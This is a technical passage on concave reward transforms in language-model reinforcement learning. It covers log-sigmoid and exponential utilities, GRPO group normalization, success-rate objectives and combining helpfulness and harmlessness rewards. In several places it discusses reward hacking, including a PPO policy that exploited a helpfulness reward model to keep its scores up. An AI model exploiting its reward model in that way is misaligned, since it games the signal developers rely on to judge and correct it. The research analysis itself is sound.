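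The log-sigmoid and z − e^(−z) are both concave, and their absolute risk aversions, σ(z) and σ(−z), are mirror images. As z increases, the log-sigmoid's slope falls from 1 to 0, so the function levels off at high rewards. The slope of z − e^(−z) falls from arbitrarily large values to 1, so the function still rewards improvements in good outputs at a nearly constant rate, while penalizing bad outputs more steeply the worse they are.

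Under both the log-sigmoid and z − e^(−z), an extra reward point at −6 is worth 403 times as much as one at +6. The curves differ on each side of the reference. Below it, a point at −6 is worth 5% more than one at −3 under the log-sigmoid, but 19 times as much under z − e^(−z). Above it, a point at +3 is worth 19 times as much as one at +6 under the log-sigmoid, but only 5% more under z − e^(−z).

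A developer who mainly fears reward hacking therefore has reason to cap the curve at high rewards, whereas one who fears rare disasters needs a curve that also steepens at low rewards. Steepening the curve there makes the reward model's errors on low-reward responses count for more. Training on z − a·e^(−bz) also causes other problems, which concern the spread of quality.

In *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) use a transform with separate settings for high and low rewards. Above a threshold, it follows a standard utility function with diminishing returns. Below the threshold, it is a straight line whose slope the developer can raise. They draw on the Inada conditions from economics, but the straight line does not meet the one that requires the slope to become infinite as consumption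 approaches zero.

Their best settings gave 2r for rewards r below zero and ln(1 + r) above. Absolute risk aversion is then zero for negative rewards and 1/(1 + r) for positive ones, and the transform has a kink at r = 0. The risk premiums for the three gambles are 0, 0.73 and 0.29. Doubling the slope for negative rewards gives harmful responses more weight but creates no aversion to variation among them.

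In their experiment, they trained Gemma 2B, a small language model, on the sum of a transformed harmlessness reward and an untransformed helpfulness reward. The baseline was the plain sum of the two rewards, and a larger language model judged the outputs. Counting ties as half a win, the transformed version scored 61% against the baseline on harmlessness and 52% on helpfulness. They then switched off each part in turn:

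| Transform of the harmlessness reward | Harmlessness score | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Steeper bottom and flattened top | 61% | 52% |
| Steeper bottom only | 57% | 59% |
| Flattened top only | 57% | 27% |

Maura-Rivero and colleagues conclude that the penalty at the bottom matters more than the flattening at the top. But the 27% is hard to explain by the shape of the curve. Flattening only the top never gives a gain in harmlessness more weight than the baseline does, so one would expect helpfulness to improve, yet the model began to dodge questions.

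One possible cause is that the threshold is a raw reward of zero for every prompt. If the harmlessness scores have an arbitrary zero that differs between prompts, similar responses can fall on different parts of the curve. The result shows that the two halves can have very different effects in training, but it is weak evidence about which half a developer should prefer.

### Whose randomness is at stake

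An investor chooses between gambles and then has to accept the outcome. A language model's responses, by contrast, are random because the model samples them, and training can change their probabilities.

Because of this difference, risk aversion has no effect in the simplest case, where there is no KL penalty or other constraint. The best policy then always gives the highest-scoring response, whichever strictly increasing u the developer chooses, so a risk-averse developer and a risk-seeking one would want the same policy.

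*CurveRL* (2026) treats the choice of utility as a reflection of the designer's attitude to risk, and places several training methods on a scale of risk preference. Its scale uses exponential utility with a risk-seeking sign, which gives more weight to high-reward responses. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and the model answers a prompt correctly with probability p. The certainty equivalent is then

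(1/η) log(1 + p(e^η − 1)),

where η sets the degree of risk seeking. This is a concave function of p. For large η, raising a prompt's success rate from 10% to 11% adds nearly nine times as much as raising it from 90% to 91%. An objective that is risk seeking about the model's samples can therefore give priority to hard prompts, which many people would call risk averse.

**The KL penalty.** Shape matters again once moving probability has a price, because the ideal policy then depends on differences in u relative to γ. But the penalty doesn't turn the policy into a cautious investor. Suppose one starting model always gives responses at z = 0, while another gives responses at −2 and +2 equally often. Without further training, the log-sigmoid favours the steady model, with an average u of −0.69 against −1.13.

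If we train both models at γ = 0.1, the steady one has no better responses to move towards. The variable one can shift almost all its probability to the responses at +2, with a KL penalty of about 0.07, and reach an objective of about −0.20. Variation in the starting model's responses is now an advantage, because training can select the good ones.

In general, the best achievable value of the objective for a prompt is γ log E[exp(u/γ)], averaged over the starting model's responses. This is the certainty equivalent of u under a risk-seeking exponential utility with λ = −1/γ. Combining that exponential with the log-sigmoid gives an absolute risk aversion towards the starting model's variation of

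σ(z) − σ(−z)/γ,

which is negative below z = ln(1/γ), the flattening point, and positive above it. With the raw reward, it is −1/γ everywhere. The log-sigmoid thus makes the whole procedure averse to variation only among responses well above the reference.

The comparison with an investor works better for prompts than for responses to a single prompt. The policy can avoid a gamble between responses by choosing the better one, but users choose the prompts. One set of parameters has to serve them all, so improving responses to some prompts may worsen responses to others. Suppose training can reach either a model with z = 0 on every prompt or one with z = +2 on half of them and z = −2 on the rest. Both average zero, but the log-sigmoid favours the first because it is concave.

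However, if both options were 6 points lower, the log-sigmoid would score them almost equally. It therefore does little to stop one failing prompt from gaining at the expense of another.

If the developer stops training early, the concave transform also affects which improvements the model has made by then. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) separates this kind of effect from a change in the goal. The paper studies a training loss that measures how far the policy's log-probabilities are from their target values. It examines the effect of replacing the average, at different places in the calculation, with a risk measure such as conditional value at risk, which averages over only the worst cases.

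Applying a risk measure across prompts, or across sampled pairs of responses, changes how much weight the algorithm gives to fitting each case but leaves the ideal policy for each prompt unchanged. Applying one across annotators, or across the opponents that a response must beat, changes the ideal policy. A concave transform of the reward has both kinds of effect, since it alters the course of training and, through the KL penalty, each prompt's ideal policy.

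### Outcomes that stay random after the response

The investor analogy is strongest when the result is still uncertain after the model has answered. Suppose the model recommends a bleaching remedy for the wine stain without knowing the colour of the shirt. The bleach might rescue a white shirt (z = +2) or ruin a coloured one (z = −2). A second answer is certain to give z = 0. If the developer transforms the reward of each outcome and then averages, the safe answer scores 0.43 higher than the bleaching answer. At γ = 0.1, this multiplies the odds of the safe answer over the bleaching answer by about 77.

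If a reward model instead gives the bleaching answer a single score of 0, the two answers have the same transformed reward. A concave transform can penalize only variation in its input, and the single score has already removed the variation that represented the risk.

Disagreement between annotators raises the same issue. Horwitz and colleagues note that average preferences can't distinguish a divisive response from one that is broadly acceptable. Suppose half the annotators prefer a response to the reference 90% of the time and the other half prefer it 10% of the time. Its overall win rate is 50%, the same as that of a response every annotator prefers half the time. A reward model fitted to the pooled comparisons with the reference gives both responses z = 0. Averaging the logarithm of the win rate across the two groups instead gives −1.20 for the divisive response and −0.69 for the other.

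Wang and colleagues derive the log-sigmoid by taking the logarithm of the probability that a response is good, and that probability already averages over judges. Both responses have a 50% chance of being good, so both should get the same transformed reward. The derivation doesn't require the second calculation, so a developer who wants to penalize disagreement between judges has to choose to do so separately.

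Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, make such a choice for uncertainty in the reward model. They replace its single score with a distribution of possible rewards for each response, for example the scores from an ensemble of reward models. The effective reward for training is then the certainty equivalent under exponential utility,

−γ log E[e^(−r/γ)].

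The effective reward approaches the ensemble's mean as γ grows and its lowest score as γ approaches zero. If the rewards are normally distributed with mean μ and variance s², the effective reward equals μ − s²/(2γ). A strictly Bayesian treatment, in which exp(r/γ) is the likelihood that a response is optimal, reverses both signs in the general formula, so uncertainty raises the effective reward. Hahami and colleagues choose the pessimistic version to reduce reward hacking.

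Their default also ties risk aversion to the KL coefficient, so that λ = 1/γ. They do this for simplicity and say that the two settings need not match. The difference matters at the coefficients developers use. Suppose eight of ten reward models score a response at z = 3 and two score it at −3:

| Method | Effective reward |
|---|---|
| Mean of the ten scores | 1.8 |
| Certainty equivalent under the log-sigmoid | 0.09 |
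| Exponential utility with γ = 1 | −1.4 |
| Exponential utility with γ = 0.02 | −2.97 |
| Formula for normal rewards with γ = 0.02 | −158 |

With γ = 0.02, the exact formula returns nearly the lowest score. The formula for normal rewards, which Hahami and colleagues recommend as the default for small ensembles, gives a value far below every score in the ensemble. They note this failure at small coefficients. The log-sigmoid's absolute risk aversion never exceeds 1, whatever the KL coefficient, so the two dissenting models affect the result without determining it. But the developer has to apply the log-sigmoid to each model's score before averaging, because applying it to the mean of 1.8 ignores the disagreement completely.

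## How training weight moves towards weak responses

Wang and colleagues say that the log-sigmoid transform makes training focus more on poor outputs than on good ones. Whether this is literally true depends on how the training algorithm uses rewards to update the model's parameters.

### Slopes and advantages

Some developers train image generators by differentiating the reward through the picture. A picture consists of continuous numbers, so they can calculate how its reward would change if a parameter θ moved slightly and every pixel changed with it. By the chain rule,

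du/dθ = u'(z) × dz/dθ.

The transform therefore multiplies each sample's contribution by the slope of the curve. For the log-sigmoid, the slope is 0.98 at z = −4, 0.5 at the reference (z = 0) and 0.018 at z = 4. If a picture at z = −4 and one at z = 4 respond equally to the parameter, the first has 55 times the weight of the second, so the gradient concentrates on poor samples.

A language model's response is a sequence of discrete words, which can't change by a tiny amount, so this derivative doesn't exist. Policy-gradient training instead weights each response by its advantage, which depends on the value of u, not its slope. For a very good response, the slope of u is near zero, but the transformed reward is close to the maximum. That reward is usually above the group's average, so the update still raises the response's probability.

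When all the responses to a prompt have rewards close to some z₀, the curve is nearly straight over that range, and the transform multiplies every advantage for the prompt by about u'(z₀). Because the curve is steeper at low rewards, a prompt that the model answers badly gets more weight than one it answers well, much as a poor picture does in image training. No single slope describes the effect when a prompt's responses range from bad to good.

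### Three responses to one prompt

Suppose the model draws three responses to a prompt, at z = −4, 0 and 4, with no KL penalty and the average of all three as the baseline. The wine example used the average of the other responses, but the choice makes little difference. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that switching between the two baselines multiplies all the advantages in a group by the same constant.

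| z | Slope, u'(z) | Raw advantage | Transformed reward, u(z) | Log-sigmoid advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.982 | −4 | −4.02 | −2.44 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.69 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 4 | −0.02 | 1.56 |

The raw reward pushes the model away from the bad response as strongly as it pulls towards the best one, and the middling response has no effect on the update. The transform makes the push 1.6 times as strong as the pull and also reinforces the middling response.

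The middling response gains because the transform lowers the threshold for reinforcement. Training reinforces a response if its transformed reward exceeds the group's average, which is −1.58 here. That average corresponds to −1.34 reward points, the group's certainty equivalent. Under the raw reward, the threshold is the mean, 0. A fourth response at z = −1 would lose probability under the raw reward and gain it under the transform.

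However, the bad response carries half of the total weight under either reward, because the advantages in a group add up to zero and only the bad response's is negative. The transform changes how the other half is divided. The raw reward gives all of it to the best response, while the log-sigmoid gives 36% of it to the middling one. In effect, training puts more emphasis on avoiding the bad response and less on which better response replaces it.

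### Would a smaller learning rate do the same?

The transform also makes the whole update smaller. Even the push away from the bad response falls from 4 to 2.44. Lowering the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, or raising γ might therefore seem to give the same result.

Lowering the learning rate has the same effect as multiplying every advantage by the same factor. Halving it, for example, is equivalent to changing advantages of −4, 0 and 4 to −2, 0 and 2, and no factor can make the advantage of 0 positive. *CurveRL* similarly notes that multiplying all prompt weights by a common positive factor changes the size of the update but not its direction.

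Raising γ is slightly different, because the KL penalty on a response depends on how far its probability has already moved. But in the ideal policy, raising γ also only rescales the rewards. At any γ, the steps from −4 to 0 and from 0 to 4 raise the log-odds equally with the raw reward, while with the log-sigmoid the lower step raises them 4.9 times as much as the upper one.

The overall shrinkage matters less than it seems to. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, note that the popular optimizers AdamW and Muon make updates whose size hardly depends on the size of the gradient. If every advantage halved, the model would still move about as far in each step. But shrinking all the advantages does change their balance with the KL penalty, as Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*. This is another reason to compare the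 raw and transformed rewards at matched KL rather than at equal γ.

### No extra weight for the very worst

The slope of the log-sigmoid is 0.993 at z = −5 and 0.99995 at z = −10, and it never exceeds 1. The curve therefore gives bad responses priority over good ones, but gives the worst responses almost no priority over other bad ones.

The next table compares the slopes of four curves and shows the advantages of three responses at −10, −5 and 0. They are scaled so that the worst response always has an advantage of −1.

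| Transform | Slope at −5 | Slope at −10 | Advantages at −10, −5 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, z | 1 | 1 | −1, 0, 1 |
| Log-sigmoid, log σ(z) | 0.993 | 0.99995 | −1, 0.05, 0.95 |
| Exponential, −e^(−z) | 148 | 22,026 | −1, 0.49, 0.51 |
| Sigmoid, σ(z) | 0.0066 | 0.000045 | −1, −0.96, 1.96 |

Exponential utility strongly rewards improving on the worst response but hardly distinguishes between the other two. The sigmoid does nearly the opposite, suppressing the responses at −10 and −5 almost equally, so a prompt with only responses like these gives the model almost nothing to learn from.

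The slopes of the exponential are so large that one terrible response could dominate a whole batch. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, derive a version that avoids this by maximizing the certainty equivalent for each prompt, (1/β) log E[e^(βr)]. The advantage of a response is then

(1/β) × (e^(βr)/M − 1),

where M is the average of e^(βr) over the group. A negative β makes the objective risk averse. At β = −1, the three responses get advantages of −1.98, 0.98 and 1.00, and in a group of N responses no advantage can fall below −(N − 1).

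Adding a constant to all of a prompt's rewards doesn't change the advantages, so this form needs no reference response, but it also can't favour prompts whose responses are weak overall. Three terrible responses get the same advantages as three excellent ones with the same gaps between them. In their own experiments, Jiang and colleagues use a positive β, which favours the best responses, because they want the model to explore more when solving mathematics problems.

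Pushing harder against bad responses can also damage the model. A negative advantage lowers the probability of a response but doesn't specify what should replace it. *Negative Advantages Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) varied the balance between positive and negative advantages when training a 3-billion-parameter search agent, and found that weighting them equally worked best. Too much weight on negative advantages degraded the model's language and eventually made training collapse, while too much on positive ones suppressed exploration.

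The advantages within a group still add up to zero under every curve in the table, so the positive and negative weights balance. But in a large group, exponential utility can put nearly all the negative weight on a single response, which is dangerous if the reward model has scored that response wrongly. The log-sigmoid limits this danger because its slope is capped.

### What group normalization removes

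Weak prompts get priority only because their advantages are larger. Group normalization in GRPO evens out this difference by dividing each prompt's advantages by the standard deviation of its rewards.

In this example, one prompt's responses have z = −5, −4 and −3, and another's have z = 3, 4 and 5. The table gives the log-sigmoid advantages before division, after dividing by each group's own standard deviation, and after dividing by one standard deviation computed from both groups' advantages.

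| z | No division | Divided by group | Divided by batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5, −4, −3 | −0.98, 0.006, 0.98 | −1.23, 0.01, 1.22 | −1.74, 0.01, 1.73 |
| 3, 4, 5 | −0.024, 0.006, 0.018 | −1.36, 0.36, 1.01 | −0.04, 0.01, 0.03 |

Before group normalization, the weak prompt's transformed rewards have 45 times the spread of the strong prompt's. Normalization makes the two spreads equal, which removes the preference for the weak prompt.

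This follows from a general property of GRPO. *ViRA* (2026) proves that GRPO's advantages stay the same if each group's rewards are multiplied by that group's own positive constant and shifted by any amount. Li and colleagues add that every group whose rewards vary has the same total squared advantage.

The curve's bend still affects the normalized advantages within each group, but mostly for the strong prompt, where it is least useful. With the raw reward, both groups would have normalized advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22. The transform leaves the weak prompt's advantages almost exactly at these values and noticeably changes only the strong prompt's.

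Normalization sometimes cancels the transform entirely. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two responses per prompt, normalization keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards, so any increasing transform has no effect. The same is true of pass-or-fail rewards in groups of any size, because the transform only replaces 0 and 1 with two other numbers.

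Group normalization also weakens the protection that saturation gives against reward hacking. A group at z = 10, 11 and 12 has almost no spread in transformed reward, but dividing by that spread restores the update to full size. Li and colleagues' implementation adds 0.0001 to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. With one-point gaps between responses, this constant starts to shrink the update noticeably only when the group is about 9 points above the reference.

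The KL penalty doesn't make up for this. GRPO normally applies it as a separate term, so dividing the advantages by a small standard deviation leaves the penalty unchanged. The division therefore changes the direction of the update in the same way as multiplying γ by that standard deviation. For groups far above the reference with one-point gaps, the standard deviation is about e^(−z), where z is now the group's average. The effective flattening point is then about z + ln(1/γ), which rises as the responses improve, so the policy never reaches it.

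Any small term added after the transform, such as a length penalty, also has a much larger effect on strong prompts. *ViRA* gives an example in which all twelve responses in a group are correct but one receives a small extra penalty. However small the penalty, that response gets an advantage of −3.32, while a wrong answer in a group that is half correct gets only −1. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) derives the general rule that a disturbance of fixed size changes the normalized advantages more when the group's spread is small. Errors in the reward model are a milder problem, because the transform shrinks them along with the real differences between responses, and dividing by the group's spread then restores both to about the size they would have with a normalized raw reward.

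Researchers had already noticed that group normalization shifts weight between prompts, an effect they call difficulty bias. Bay and Yearick show that dividing by the group's standard deviation changes the training objective, while subtracting the group's average does not. They study pass-or-fail rewards, whose standard deviation is small when the model nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails.

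Using success rates on about 216,000 mathematics problems, they calculate that the division raises such problems' share of the total update from 14% to 25% for very large groups. In a simplified simulation with groups of eight, the share rose only from 14% to 17%. The extra weight goes to both very hard and very easy problems. With the log-sigmoid, saturation narrows the spread only for prompts with good responses, so undoing that narrowing shifts weight towards these prompts, which need the least help.

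Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, subtracts the group's average reward but doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation. Jiang and colleagues also leave out the division, because they consider it a source of bias. Another option, which Wei and colleagues use to normalize PPO's advantages, is to divide by one standard deviation for the whole batch. This preserves the ratio between any two advantages, so the 45-fold difference remains, as the last column of the table shows. DAPO, another GRPO variant, discards groups in which every response has the same reward, but this wouldn't remove saturated groups, because their rewards still differ slightly.

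How much the choice matters in practice is less clear. Wei and colleagues warn that the standard deviations of continuous rewards can differ between groups by orders of magnitude, so uninformative groups get too much weight. They focus on the undivided version for simulated control tasks but keep the division for language models.

Li and colleagues compared group and batch scaling while training models to recommend films. Group scaling improved recall by 0.69 percentage points for a 2-billion-parameter model and made no clear difference for the 4- and 9-billion-parameter models. But their rewards were 0 or 1. They show that with groups of eight, the non-zero standard deviations of such rewards differ by a factor of at most 1.51, so dividing by them can't distort much.

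They also tried fractional rewards, whose spreads can differ far more. One run with group scaling diverged, and its KL divergence rose from 0.6 to about 47, but another model trained normally once they controlled the length of its lists.

None of these comparisons used a log-sigmoid reward, and Wang and colleagues trained with PPO, so they did not test the transform under GRPO's group normalization. Still, the calculation above gives developers who want to prioritize weak prompts good reason to drop the per-group division or use a single scale for the whole batch.

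## Responses, prompts and properties: what the concave function is applied to

The effect of a concave function depends on what it is applied to. A developer can favour weak prompts directly by applying the function to the model's success rate on each prompt instead of to the reward of each response. Another option is to score a response on several properties, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and apply the function to each score before adding them up.

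| Input to the curve | Objective, before the KL penalty | What a concave curve discourages |
|---|---|---|
| A response's reward, z | Average of u(z) over prompts and responses | Rewards that vary from response to response |
| A prompt's success rate, p | Average of h(p) over prompts | Success rates that vary from prompt to prompt |
| A response's reward on property i, zᵢ | Average of Σ u(zᵢ) over prompts and responses | Responses that are strong on one property and weak on another |

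Suppose one model gives two answers to a prompt equally often. The first beats the reference 99% of the time and the second 1% of the time. Another model always gives an answer that wins half the time. If a win counts as a success, both models have p = 0.5, so log p is −0.69 for both. The average of log σ(z) over responses is −2.31 for the first model and −0.69 for the second. The first model's inconsistency therefore lowers its score only when the logarithm is taken before averaging.

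### Pass-or-fail rewards

In mathematics and programming, the reward is often 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A transform of that reward has only two values, and its average over the model's responses is

E[u(r)] = u(0) + p × (u(1) − u(0)).

This is linear in p, whatever shape u has between 0 and 1. Training on any increasing u is therefore the same as training on the raw reward with γ divided by u(1) − u(0). For the log-sigmoid with a reference of 0, the difference is 0.38, so the transform has the same effect as multiplying γ by 2.6.

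It also expresses no attitude to risk, because a pass-or-fail reward has no guaranteed intermediate payoff to choose over a gamble, and everyone prefers a higher chance of passing.

Using different references for different prompts would change the balance between prompts, but not necessarily in the intended direction. If the developer set each prompt's reference to its current success rate p, then u(1) − u(0) would be 0.40 at p = 0.1 and 0.60 at p = 0.9. The easier prompt would get more weight because its higher reference puts both outcomes on a steeper part of the curve.

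### Concave functions of the success rate

To favour hard prompts when rewards are pass or fail, the developer has to apply the concave function h to the pass probability p itself. By the chain rule, a small change in the model changes h(p) by h'(p) times the change in p, so h'(p) is the weight on the prompt.

| Objective | h(p) | Weight at p = 0.1 | At 0.5 | At 0.9 | Ratio, 0.1 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
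| Average success | p | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO with large groups | 2 arcsin √p | 3.3 | 2 | 3.3 | 1 |
| Log success | log p | 10 | 2 | 1.1 | 9 |
| At least one success in four tries | 1 − (1 − p)⁴ | 2.9 | 0.5 | 0.004 | 729 |

If the objective is the average success rate, a small increase in a prompt's success rate p counts the same on every prompt. If the objective averages log p instead, the same increase counts 9 times as much on the prompt with p = 0.1 as on the one with p = 0.9. If it averages the probability of at least one success in four tries, the increase counts 729 times as much.

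Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, identify the h that each of several common algorithms maximizes. REINFORCE, the plain policy-gradient step, maximizes average success. Training only on the correct answers, with the update averaged over them, comes close to maximizing log p. GRPO's group normalization leads to the arcsine, which is concave only below p = 0.5, so it gives extra weight to easy prompts as well as hard ones.

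*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar et al., 2026) introduces MaxRL, a practical method based on the logarithm. Suppose the model answers each of two prompts eight times and gets one correct answer on the first and seven on the second. REINFORCE divides the update by the number of samples, so the correct answers have a total weight of 1/8 on the first prompt and 7/8 on the second. MaxRL divides by the number of correct answers, so the total is 1 on both. A prompt with no correct answers still contributes nothing.

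Tajwar and colleagues prove that, in its simplest form, MaxRL with N samples follows the first N terms of the series

log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …].

Here (1 − p)^k is the probability that k tries all fail, so log p combines the chances of success in one try, two tries, three tries and so on. Cutting the series short limits the weight on very hard prompts. With eight samples, a prompt's weight is at most 8, whereas the full logarithm gives a prompt with p = 0.001 a weight of 1,000.

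Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any h to the plain average. Every increasing h is largest at p = 1, so a flexible enough model, trained to the optimum, would reach p = 1 on every prompt whichever h was used. But real training runs stop well short of that, and raising p on one prompt can lower it on another. The choice of h then affects which prompts improve, and Davis and Recht accept that the best choice depends on the task.

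MaxRL is named after maximum likelihood, the usual objective in supervised learning, but that connection is a weak argument for using the logarithm. Davis and Recht point out that log p is a likelihood in the usual sense only if a prompt has a single correct answer. *CurveRL* adds that the classical argument for maximum likelihood assumes a fixed source of data, whereas here the model being trained generates the data.

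A more direct interpretation is that the sum of log p over all prompts is the log-probability of answering every prompt correctly, with one try at each. Maximizing this sum suits a developer for whom one failure is as bad as many, which is unusual.

### Four tries and gambling

Success in four tries encourages gambling on each prompt, even though the 729-to-1 ratio makes it look like the most cautious of these objectives. A wrong answer doesn't lower the reward as long as one of the other three is right. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) works this out for one such method, which sets an answer's advantage based on whether the group would still contain a success without it. Wrong answers always get an advantage of zero, and a correct answer gets a positive advantage only if it is the only correct one in the group.

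With graded rewards, Jiang and colleagues define the corresponding objective as the expected highest reward among the tries. Suppose one policy always gets a reward of 0.5, while another gets 1 a fifth of the time and 0 otherwise. The first policy has the higher average reward, 0.5 against 0.2, but the second has the higher expected best of four tries, 0.59 against 0.5.

Pass-or-fail rewards can also favour gambling if the model can't tell which answer is right. In a set of questions with four possible answers each, the first answer might be correct for 40% of the questions and each of the others for 20%, with nothing in a question to show which answer is correct. A model that always gives the first answer is right 40% of the time, however many tries it has. A model that guesses in proportion to these frequencies is right 28% of the time on a single try, but is right at least once in four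 tries 70% of the time.

Maximizing log p leads to exactly this proportional guessing, because always giving the first answer leaves p = 0 on most questions. Proportional guessing raises p on the hardest questions but lowers the average. This helps a programmer who can run four candidate programs against a test suite, but hurts a user who reads a single answer.

### Risk seeking about responses, risk averse about prompts

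*CurveRL* places REINFORCE, GRPO and MaxRL on its scale of risk preference, and calls the logarithm risk-seeking even though it favours hard prompts. This follows from the scale's formula, (1/η) log(1 + p(e^η − 1)). As η approaches zero, the formula becomes p, the objective of REINFORCE. For large η, it is close to 1 + (log p)/η, so maximizing it amounts to maximizing log p. The logarithm is therefore at the risk-seeking extreme for responses, but it is risk averse about differences between prompts because it is concave in p.

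The curvature in p comes from the logarithm outside the average. At η = 4, a percentage point of success is worth 7.7 times as much at p = 0.1 as at p = 0.9. At η = −4, which is risk averse about responses, it is worth 7.7 times as much at p = 0.9 as at p = 0.1. A developer who chose a negative η out of caution would therefore favour easy prompts.

GRPO fits the scale only loosely because its weight rises again above p = 0.5, whereas for any positive η the weight falls steadily as p rises.

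The paper's own method applies the logarithm to a prompt's rank among recent success rates instead of to p. The experiments used two Qwen3 base models, trained on about 53,000 mathematics problems with eight answers per problem. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved across five benchmarks.

| Method | 1.7B model, one try | 1.7B, 64 tries | 4B model, one try | 4B, 64 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
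| Before training | 12.5 | 33.8 | 16.5 | 41.4 |
| GRPO | 16.1 | 32.6 | 25.1 | 43.7 |
| MaxRL | 16.9 | 37.7 | 26.4 | 48.7 |
| CurveRL | 17.1 | 39.9 | 26.7 | 53.4 |

MaxRL beats GRPO by about one point with a single try and about five points with 64 tries. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 tries, so the 64-try score is roughly the share of problems the model can solve at all. Favouring hard prompts seems to have increased that share without the loss of single-try accuracy seen in the guessing example.

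Tajwar and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their own runs, where GRPO and a policy-gradient method without normalization pushed the success rates of individual prompts towards 0 or 1, while MaxRL kept them spread over a broad range. All of this evidence comes from automatically checked tasks, and Tajwar and colleagues say that MaxRL does not extend directly to graded rewards.

### Good on every property

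For several properties, Wang and colleagues extend the argument that gave them the log-sigmoid. Let Gᵢ equal 1 if a judge would prefer the response to the reference on property i. The goal is now to sample from the starting model's responses, conditional on their being good on every property. As before, the right transformed reward is the log-probability of being good:

u = log p(G₁ = 1 and … and Gₙ = 1 | x, y).

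The separate reward models give only the probability for each property, σ(zᵢ). Wang and colleagues therefore assume that, for a given prompt and response, the judgement on one property is independent of the judgements on the others. The joint probability is then the product of the separate ones, and its logarithm is a sum:

u = Σ log σ(zᵢ).

This is their Theorem 2. Each property has its own reference.

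In their example, one response beats the reference with probability 0.9 on each of two properties, and another does so with probabilities 0.45 and 0.99. The raw rewards are log-odds, so adding them multiplies the odds. The product is 9 × 9 = 81 for the first response and 0.818 × 99 ≈ 81 for the second. The two responses therefore tie when the raw rewards are summed, although the second loses to the reference on one property more often than not.

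The probability of being good on both is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for the first response and 0.45 × 0.99 ≈ 0.45 for the second. The transformed sum favours the first, balanced response by about 1.8 to 1 at γ = 1 and by about 395 to 1 at γ = 0.1.

At a win probability of q, each log-sigmoid has a slope of 1 − q, so for the unbalanced response an extra reward point on the weak property is worth 55 times as much as one on the strong property.

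This preference for balance nearly disappears when both properties are far below their references, because the curve is almost straight there. At γ = 1, a response with z = −6 on both properties is favoured over one with −10 on one property and −2 on the other by a factor of only 1.13.

### When the judgements are not independent

The assumption allows helpfulness and harmlessness to conflict across responses, as they often do. It fails if judgements of different properties are correlated for a single response. For example, some judges may be strict about every property, or two properties may overlap so much that a judge who approves one nearly always approves the other. The sum then counts the same fault twice.

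Dependence between the two properties hardly affects the comparison of the two responses above. Whatever the dependence, the probability of being good on both properties is at least the sum of the two probabilities minus 1, and at most the smaller of the two. That probability is therefore 0.80 to 0.90 for the balanced response and 0.44 to 0.45 for the other, so the balanced response is 1.78 to 2.05 times as likely to be good on both.

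With many properties, dependence between the judgements can reverse the ranking of two responses. Suppose one response has a 90% chance of approval on each of ten criteria, and another has a 50% chance on one criterion and is certain to satisfy the other nine. If the judgements are independent, the first response satisfies all ten criteria with probability 0.35, and the second is better at 0.5. If the first response's ten judgements always agree, it satisfies all ten with probability 0.9 and is better than the second.

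In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) consider criteria that all indicate one underlying quality. They estimate that quality from the pattern of verdicts instead of adding points, much as an examiner might estimate ability from a set of test answers. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way scored an average of 1.7 points higher across four sets of tasks than it did when trained with GRPO.

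### Helpful and harmless at once

Wang and colleagues tested the sum of log-sigmoids on dialogues where annotators had compared responses for helpfulness or harmlessness. They trained a small reward model for each property. Their baseline was a weighted sum of the two raw rewards, for which they tried nine weights and reported the best.

The first experiment used best-of-k sampling, with k up to 191. Transforming a single reward makes no difference in best-of-k sampling, so any gain must come from how the two rewards are combined. The second experiment trained the model with PPO, using only prompts from the helpfulness data.

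A response counted as a win if a larger reward model scored it above the starting model's median on both properties. The transformed sum produced more wins than the baseline in both best-of-k sampling and PPO. The advantage was present at low KL divergence, where Wang and colleagues expect little reward hacking, and grew much larger at high divergence, where the baseline's results deteriorated.

A response's two rewards were also more often similar with the transformed sum than with the raw sum, where one tended to be much higher than the other. In the PPO runs, the raw-sum policy reached very high harmlessness scores and then exploited the helpfulness reward model more heavily to keep that score up.

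These results support the derivation, with two reservations. First, a win required success on both properties, which the transformed sum is designed to achieve, although choosing the baseline's weights by the same criterion makes the comparison fairer. Second, the larger reward model was trained on the same comparisons as the two small ones, so it may share some of their errors.

The experiments used the references to balance the two properties. For best-of-k, each property's reference was its median under the starting model. For PPO, where the best baseline gave helpfulness a weight of 0.6, the helpfulness reference was the 75th percentile. Raising a property's reference delays its saturation, so training continues to improve that property for longer.

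Wang and colleagues left the two log-sigmoids unweighted because they saw no clear meaning in a weight. But a weight can be interpreted using the panel of judges, because doubling the weight on harmlessness doubles the number of judges who must approve the response as harmless.

### Saturating rubric scores

Other developers score responses with a rubric, a list of criteria that each earn points. Suppose a rubric for the wine question scores three criteria from 0 to 1: whether the advice saves the shirt, whether the steps are clear, and whether the tone is friendly. A friendly answer that ruins the shirt scores 0, 1 and 1, and a plainer answer that saves it scores 1, 0.5 and 0.4. The answer that ruins the shirt has the higher total, 2 to 1.9. If each criterion's score is capped at 0.5, the answer that saves the shirt wins by 1.4 to 1.

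Saturation can do this only if the criteria have graded scores. If each criterion is pass or fail, applying a concave function to its score only changes the criterion's weight, as with a pass-or-fail reward.

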